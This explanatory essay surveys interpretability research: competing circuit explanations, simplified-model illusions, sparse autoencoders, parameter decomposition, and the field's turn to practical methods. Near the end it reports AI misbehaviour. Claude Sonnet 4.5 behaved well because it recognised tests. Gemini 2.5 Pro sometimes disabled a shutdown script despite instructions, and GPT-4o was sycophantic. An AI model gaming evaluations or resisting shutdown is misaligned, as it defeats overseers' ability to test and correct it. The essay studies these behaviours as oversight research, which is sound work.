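A network could compute whether exactly one of two inputs is yes in several ways. It could check that at least one input is yes and that they are not both yes. Or it could check for "first but not second" and "second but not first", and answer yes if either is true. Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

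The researchers found 85 circuits in this one network that gave the right answer every time. They then tried to interpret each unit as a simple logical operation such as "and" or "or". On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations consistent with its activations, for a total of more than 45,000. They also started from two possible methods and looked for each inside the network. Both methods passed a test in which the researchers changed intermediate values and checked whether the output changed as the method predicted.

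As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one circuit with one interpretation. Choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation either.

The task has only four combinations of inputs, apart from some random noise, so a circuit has to get very little right to count as perfect. A behaviour that depends on more inputs should have fewer valid explanations. The experiments partly support this, since networks trained to compute several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, but the number did not clearly keep falling after four operations. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results might not apply to large language models, but they argue that someone would have to show why the problem goes away. They also found more than 3,000 valid circuits in the last few layers of a somewhat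 larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

Stricter tests could also reduce the number of circuits. Some of the 85 may be overlapping or duplicate parts of one redundant mechanism. Wang and colleagues' completeness test would count a circuit as incomplete if it left out a duplicate that the network also uses. Méloux and colleagues similarly suggest that an explanation should account for the parts it excludes and pass several kinds of test.

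It may also be enough for an explanation to be useful. Physicists can describe the same motion using forces or energy, and both descriptions give identical predictions. If two explanations of a network predict the same results for every output and every intervention that matters, a user may not need to choose between them. But they may predict different results if an engineer removes a particular unit. At most one of them can then be right, so the choice matters for that question.

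A related dispute concerns interventions. Makelov and colleagues argued in 2023 that changing a network's activations can produce the expected output through a pathway that the network does not normally use, so the experiment would seem to confirm a wrong explanation. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reply that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues also point out that the disputed explanations still let people predict and control the network. This supports the explanations' usefulness but does not show that the network normally works the way they describe.

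### Simplified models on new inputs

An explanation can also match a network on familiar inputs and fail on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to close brackets in the right order. The training examples used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten levels deep.

The researchers then simplified the numbers that determine where the second layer's attention head attends. Each position had a list of 32 such numbers, which they reduced to the few combinations that varied most. With only four combinations, the simplified model gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave a different answer, so someone who trusted it would have underestimated the original.

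Another simplification had the opposite effect. The researchers made the head attend only to the highest-scoring position instead of spreading its attention over several. The simplified model matched the original on new arrangements but not on more deeply nested brackets, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone who relied on it would have overestimated how well the original performs on deep nesting.

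A similar problem occurred in larger models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Simplified versions matched the originals less closely on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for words that had already appeared in the code. In one model, simplifying a single attention head reduced agreement on these words to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages.

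One likely reason is that these methods keep the features that vary most, which are not always the most important. In the bracket models, the simplified numbers captured broad facts, such as whether a bracket was at an odd or even level. This was usually enough for examples like those in the training data, but new ones required finer distinctions.

Friedman and colleagues suggest that including unusual inputs when building the simplification might narrow the gap, although it could still miss rare or weak signals. The gap didn't appear everywhere. The simplified code models matched the originals about as well on deeply nested Java as on ordinary Java, perhaps because other clues in real code help identify the right bracket. The experiments simplified one component at a time in small models, so they don't show how large the problem is for a whole circuit in a large model.

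Gao and colleagues' bracket circuit shows that an explanation can hold on new inputs. They knew how the circuit combined its inputs, so they could predict where it would go wrong and check the prediction against the full network. A simplified model that only reproduces the original's answers provides no basis for such a prediction. But an explanation that describes internal steps may still not carry over to new inputs. Ameisen and colleagues say that even if their features reproduced the activations perfectly on the training data, the features might have learned a different function that gives different results on other data.

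Neuroscientists have had the same difficulty studying the eye. Much of the early research on how the retina encodes images used simple bars and grids. Later experiments with more natural images found cells that respond only when an object moves differently from its background, which tests with simple patterns could not have revealed.

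## Whether explained behaviours add up to an explained model

Researchers can explain how a network closes a bracket, plans a rhyme or picks a name. It is tempting to infer that they could explain everything else in the same way, given enough time. This would work for a piano. Someone who has learned what one key does can go on to the other 87, and no key changes the note another one plays. For a neural network, the inference needs four things to be true:

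- someone can list the network's behaviours;
- the circuits behind them mostly work independently of one another;
- the behaviours researchers have already explained are typical of the rest;
- people can still use the collection of explanations once it is complete.

Nobody has a list of what a large language model can do, and it isn't clear how to write one. Closing brackets in Python and closing them in an essay might count as one behaviour or two. Looking inside the network doesn't settle this, because one part can serve several behaviours. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same feature both to add 36 and 59 and to work out the year a journal volume was published.

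The behaviours that researchers have explained are a poor sample of what a model does. Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple, and Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even if those prompts had been a random sample, we would expect the same methods to work on only about a quarter of other prompts. The prompts where the methods failed may also share something that makes them harder to explain, such as computations that the features don't capture.

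Some researchers avoid both problems by describing the whole network at once. They list its parts instead of its behaviours, then measure how well the list accounts for everything the network does.

### Rewriting activations as features

A *sparse autoencoder* rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Like a probe, each feature corresponds to a direction in the activations, but training finds the directions without any labels. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the standard definition, which has two steps:

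- The encoder works out how active each feature is: **f** = σ(*W*_enc **x** + **b**_enc), where **x** is the list of activations.
- The decoder rebuilds the activations from the features: **x̂** = *W*_dec **f** + **b**_dec.

Training penalises differences between **x** and **x̂**, and either penalises feature activity or limits how many features can be active at once.

Suppose a layer has two units and the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) are exactly five times the third feature, so one active feature describes them completely. The activations (3, 5) are not a multiple of any feature. If only one feature can be active, the autoencoder's closest approximation is 5.8 times the third, or (3.48, 4.64), and the difference is an error that no feature explains.

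Researchers usually report the share of the variation in a model's activations that an autoencoder reproduces. Delisle and Tan (2026) show in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that this figure can be very misleading. Many language models have a few activations with enormous values, which can be much the same whatever the text is about. As a result, a single direction can account for up to 99.9% of the variation. If an autoencoder perfectly reproduces a direction that carries 99% of the variation but misses 30% of the rest, it misses only 0.3% of the total and scores 99.7%.

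Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on ten models, allowing 64 active features at a time. For Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, the autoencoder scored 99.96% on the usual measure but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction. Across the models they tested, the standard autoencoders missed between 12% and 33% of this variation. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work by Engels and colleagues, who found that a simple linear formula can predict much of an autoencoder's error from the activations. The error therefore can't be pure noise, and the autoencoder must be leaving out some regular structure.

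The list of features also changes from one training run to the next. Delisle and Tan trained several autoencoders on the same activations with different random starting weights, and counted two features as a match if their directions were similar enough. They ranked the features by how much removing them worsened the language model's predictions. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

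The dominant direction caused most of this difference. An autoencoder can reproduce it with one feature or with several whose other effects cancel out, and different runs learned different combinations. Removing one feature from such a combination breaks the cancellation, so the feature seems important. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back afterwards, the share of top-50 features with a match rose to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

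Even with this correction, only 44–68% of all features had a match in another run. The dictionaries may still capture much of the same information, since other researchers have found that groups of features recur more reliably than single features. But a researcher who labelled every feature in one dictionary would have labelled one of many possible sets, and could not assume that each feature was a separate part of the network.

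### Splitting the weights into parts

Features describe the results of a network's calculations but not how the network reaches them. Researchers at Goodfire and their collaborators therefore split the network's weights instead. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) tested one version of this idea on toy models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applied a stronger version to a small but complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The researchers split the attention and MLP weights, which account for about 28 million of those parameters.

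Each part reads the activations along one direction and writes its result along another. Suppose a part reads the first activation minus the second and adds twice the result to the first output. If the activations are 5 and 3, it adds 4. If they are both 4, it adds nothing, so we could delete the part without changing the output for that input. All the parts and a small remainder sum to the original weights.

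A second network estimates which parts the model needs at each position in a text. Training reduces the number of parts it marks as needed, while requiring that the model's output stay nearly the same when the other parts are weakened or removed in any combination. Only testing what happens when all of them are removed together would miss parts that cancel each other out. If one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing either one changes the output by 5. Both parts affect the calculation, so both should count as needed.

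The method found 9,972 parts in use. The model needed an average of 205 of them, or about 2%, at any one position. Many had a clear role, such as responding to a particular kind of word. Some parts in the attention layers were spread across several heads, so researchers studying one head at a time would have missed them.

### How much performance the descriptions lose

Researchers can measure what a description leaves out by running it in place of the original model. The loss in the following table is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct next piece of text. The third column converts the loss back into a typical probability. The last column shows how much of its training the original model needed to reach the same loss.

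| Version of the model | Loss | Typical probability of the correct text | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 6.7% | 100% |
| All the parts, without the remainder | 2.72 | 6.6% | 82% |
| Unneeded parts weakened at random | 2.84 | 5.8% | 27% |
| Only parts with an estimated importance above 0 | 2.94 | 5.3% | 12% |
| Only parts with an estimated importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 4.9% | 8% |

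The second row shows that little is missing from the list of parts. But that version uses every part on every input, so it is no easier to follow than the original. A person might be able to follow the versions that use only a few hundred parts at a time, but those predict text only about as well as the original model did after roughly a tenth of its training.

This gap looks small in the loss column but large in the training column, because models improve quickly at first and then very slowly. Neither column shows which abilities are missing. The simplified model might be slightly worse at everything, or it might match the original on common text but fail on rare cases, which matter more for safety.

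For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features that replaced a single layer of GPT-4. The modified model performed like one with 10% of GPT-4's training. The comparison is rough because the two models differ greatly in size and may not have been trained equally efficiently. Still, an error this large from one layer suggests that replacing every layer of a large model would reduce its performance much more.

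### Whether the parts can be combined

Explanations can be exact for every single case and still not explain the model. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine a false decomposition that invents a separate part for every training text. Each part reproduces the model's output on its own text and is switched off for all the others. Every local explanation is then exact, but together they are only a table of answers, which doesn't show how the model works or what it will do with a new text. For the addition network, the equivalent would be 12,769 statements such as "for 100 and 20, the answer is 7", which someone could collect without learning about the circular method.

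To rule this out, Bushnaq and colleagues require explanations to survive being merged. Suppose the model needs the set of parts *S*₁ for one input and *S*₂ for another. A model that contains both sets should still give roughly the right output for each input:

*f*(*x*₁ | *S*₁) ≈ *f*(*x*₁ | *S*₁ ∪ *S*₂) and *f*(*x*₂ | *S*₂) ≈ *f*(*x*₂ | *S*₁ ∪ *S*₂)

The table of answers should fail, because the part invented for one text would interfere with the output for another. If the condition holds, researchers can merge explanations of single texts into an explanation of bracket closing, then merge that with explanations of other behaviours, and continue towards the whole model. The condition is a precise version of the requirement that circuits be largely independent.

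The decomposition meets this requirement only partly, because removing supposedly unneeded parts can do great damage in some combinations. Bushnaq and colleagues had a program search for the most damaging combination. After 20 search steps, removing the parts it had found typically made the text that the original model would write about 2.3 times less likely. After 160 steps, that text was more than ten billion times less likely.

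Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete resistance to such searches may not be desirable. A search can exploit tiny irregularities in thousands of parts that would never line up in practice, much like the worst-case errors that weakened Gross and colleagues' proofs. Bushnaq's team suggests requiring only that the decomposition survive the changes people are likely to make. That is reasonable for editing a model, but for merging explanations, the important combinations are the sets of parts that other inputs need. The team proposes aiming future searches at those sets and says it remains unclear whether the current decomposition is robust enough for merging.

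Bushnaq and colleagues also haven't explained how the parts work together. Their attribution graphs trace which parts influence which others on a few prompts, but nobody could calculate the model's output from a graph alone. The 205 parts active at one position form 20,910 pairs that might interact, and the full list of parts forms nearly 50 million. Most pairs may not interact. An early investigation also suggested that the interactions are simpler than they could have been, though Bushnaq and colleagues say this is far from definitive.

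### Whether anyone could use the result

Each part is defined by between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on the kind of layer it is in, so the full list of 9,972 parts takes up between 15 and 38 million numbers, compared with 28 million for the weights they describe. The decomposition makes the model easier to study by showing which 2% of the parts to look at for a given input, but it does not make the model smaller. We would expect this if the model had no short exact description, but it doesn't prove that none exists.

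A list of labels would be much shorter. At ten words each, the labels would come to about 100,000 words, which would take about seven hours to read. If the number of parts grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with seven billion weights would have about 2.5 million parts, and reading their labels would take most of a working year, which a team could manage. But a label such as "responds to German text" does not specify what a part does to the output, and the labels leave out how the parts interact.

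One way to test whether such labels are useful is to edit the model with them. Bushnaq and colleagues picked a part involved in completing emoticons and altered what it writes, which made the model more likely to put an "o" after a colon. Ordinary retraining on 947 examples achieved the same thing with fewer side effects elsewhere in the data than the edit, but retraining on ten examples caused more. They acknowledge choosing emoticons because few parts seemed to be involved. In a small hackathon project, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, retraining worked better when it changed only the one part whose label was exclusively about German.

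In a forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team says the approach is "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. The model they split is about a hundredth the size of Qwen-2.5-7B, so the claim still needs testing.

### High investment and low returns

Hendrycks and Hiscott's AI Frontiers commentary argues that the field's record is a reason to expect failure. Researchers and companies have spent over a decade and millions of dollars on interpretability, and in their view the returns have been "roughly nonexistent". They give these examples:

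| Method | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Pictures of what excites a single unit in an image classifier | Many units respond to several unrelated things |
| Maps of the most important parts of an image | Some maps barely changed when researchers randomised layers of the network |
| Sentences that most excite a unit in BERT | The pattern disappeared when researchers used a different set of sentences |
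| A circuit in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters | The work took months, and the circuit did worse when the question format changed slightly |
| Sparse autoencoders | They were worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful requests |

These failures are real, and in several of them an explanation built on one set of inputs did not hold for another. But the list is selective. It leaves out the addition network, the name-choosing circuit and the work on rhymes, and it includes maps of important pixels, which do not attempt to reverse-engineer anything. It also predates the work on networks with mostly zero weights. The record is good evidence that explaining large networks is slow and that early claims tend to be scaled back. It is weaker evidence that a complete explanation is impossible, because researchers have had usable tools for only a few years.

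Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend working from the top down, as meteorologists do when they study weather systems instead of molecules. They favour looking for patterns of activity across many units that represent something like honesty, then strengthening or weakening them. This approach doesn't require a full inventory, but it relies on the kind of signal that deception probes use. Kumar's probes failed on unfamiliar kinds of deception, so a higher-level description may still fail on new inputs.

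In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) responds to the view that complex networks can't be explained. He argues that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things, which biologists study undiscouraged. Access does make experiments much easier, but researchers already have every weight of the networks they study, and the difficulty is how many there are. Biologists have also made progress without a complete account of any animal, which supports studying networks but not the hope of explaining one completely.

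Potts has a better answer to the charge that interpretability has produced almost nothing useful. He points out that in 2013 Zeiler and Fergus used a method for explaining image classifiers to build a better one, and that the discovery of induction heads, which also appear in the name-choosing circuit, led to improvements in other kinds of language model. These examples contradict the charge, but they all came from partial understanding, so they don't show that explained behaviours are adding up to an explained model.

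Potts concedes most on safety. In August 2025, he could not name a safety success story for interpretability. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit to find or fix the problem. If his own livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on large teams trying to make it misbehave and treat interpretability as a long-term investment.

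### Laws in place of an inventory

Simon and colleagues would not try to complete the inventory. They observe that a map as detailed as the world would be as big as the world and of little use. They expect a theory resembling mechanics in physics, and point to simplified networks that mathematicians can solve exactly, calculations that become easier as networks get wider or deeper, and regularities that appear across many different networks. Theory already helps engineers choose training settings on a small model and transfer them to a large one.

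In effect, they accept that a complete description would be too long to use, but deny that science needs one. They compare their theory to physics and mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect the two to support each other. A law might predict the average error of a model twice the size, which is valuable to the company paying for it. It would not explain why the bank's software gave Steve a limit of $14,200, or reveal whether a model has a dangerous behaviour that rarely appears. Someone would still have to study the particular network to find out. General laws therefore provide a different kind of global knowledge, and do not complete an explanation built up circuit by circuit.

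### The turn to practical questions

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to aim at complete reverse engineering. Its leader, Neel Nanda, who was also the first author of the addition network study, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field's goal was probably dead. In late 2025, the team explained its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team now starts from a practical problem, picks a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first.

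The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. It spent much of 2024 on them and judged its progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations with a given number of features. In hindsight, nobody knew how much a lower error mattered. The team predicted that probes built from a few features would generalise better to unfamiliar inputs, but this was mostly false. Autoencoders did help researchers find things they had not thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had hidden in a model. When researchers already knew what they were looking for, it was usually better to build a dataset and study it directly.

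The team's main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour in its existing tests had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well because of it. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations that tracked this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. This is close to the success story that Potts had wanted a few months earlier. The researchers needed only one direction to do this and did not have to explain the model as a whole. Autoencoders did no better than this simple method.

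In another case, the DeepMind team studied why Gemini 2.5 Pro, while solving a series of maths problems, sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, even after an instruction to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept being shut down. When they added that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The team had explained one alarming behaviour well enough to remove it without looking inside the model to identify any circuits.

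Other researchers disagree with the change. Leo Gao, who led the research on networks with mostly zero weights, argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that full understanding should remain the goal, because knowing the mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is going on. He cites the increasingly simple and faithful circuits researchers have found. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a post from 2026, objects that requiring every method to beat a simple baseline on some task would select for methods that score well rather than methods that produce understanding. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* sees merit in both sides and proposes training AI systems to do the interpreting. Like ARC's plan, this would avoid the limits on what people can read, but people would need a way to check the results.

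In turning to practical questions, the DeepMind team accepts part of the pessimistic argument. It agrees that nobody can explain a large network completely with present methods, and it no longer plans as if someone soon will. But it bases this view on slow progress, not on a proof that networks have no short description, and it says it can't rule out that more ambitious work would succeed with more time and money. It also holds that an incomplete explanation can be worth having.

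The change is a drawback for anyone who wants a guarantee. *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, a forum post, quotes Nanda as saying that he sees no realistic prospect of understanding models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. The same issue came up in the 2022 discussion of Krueger's *Cars and Elephants*. One commenter argued that researchers could get some evidence about whether a model is lying without knowing how it chooses between "is" and "was". Krueger doubted this because he thought detecting a lie might depend on such details. Another commenter suggested that a partial understanding could still put limits on what a model might do, and Scott Emmons asked how anyone would know that the part they didn't understand would not break those limits.

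Gross and colleagues' proofs give one answer to Emmons, because they allow for the worst effect that the unexplained part of a network could have. The proofs still give a useful guarantee for tiny networks. But in the language model that Bushnaq and colleagues split into parts, the worst combination of supposedly unneeded parts could change the output almost completely, so the same approach would guarantee very little.
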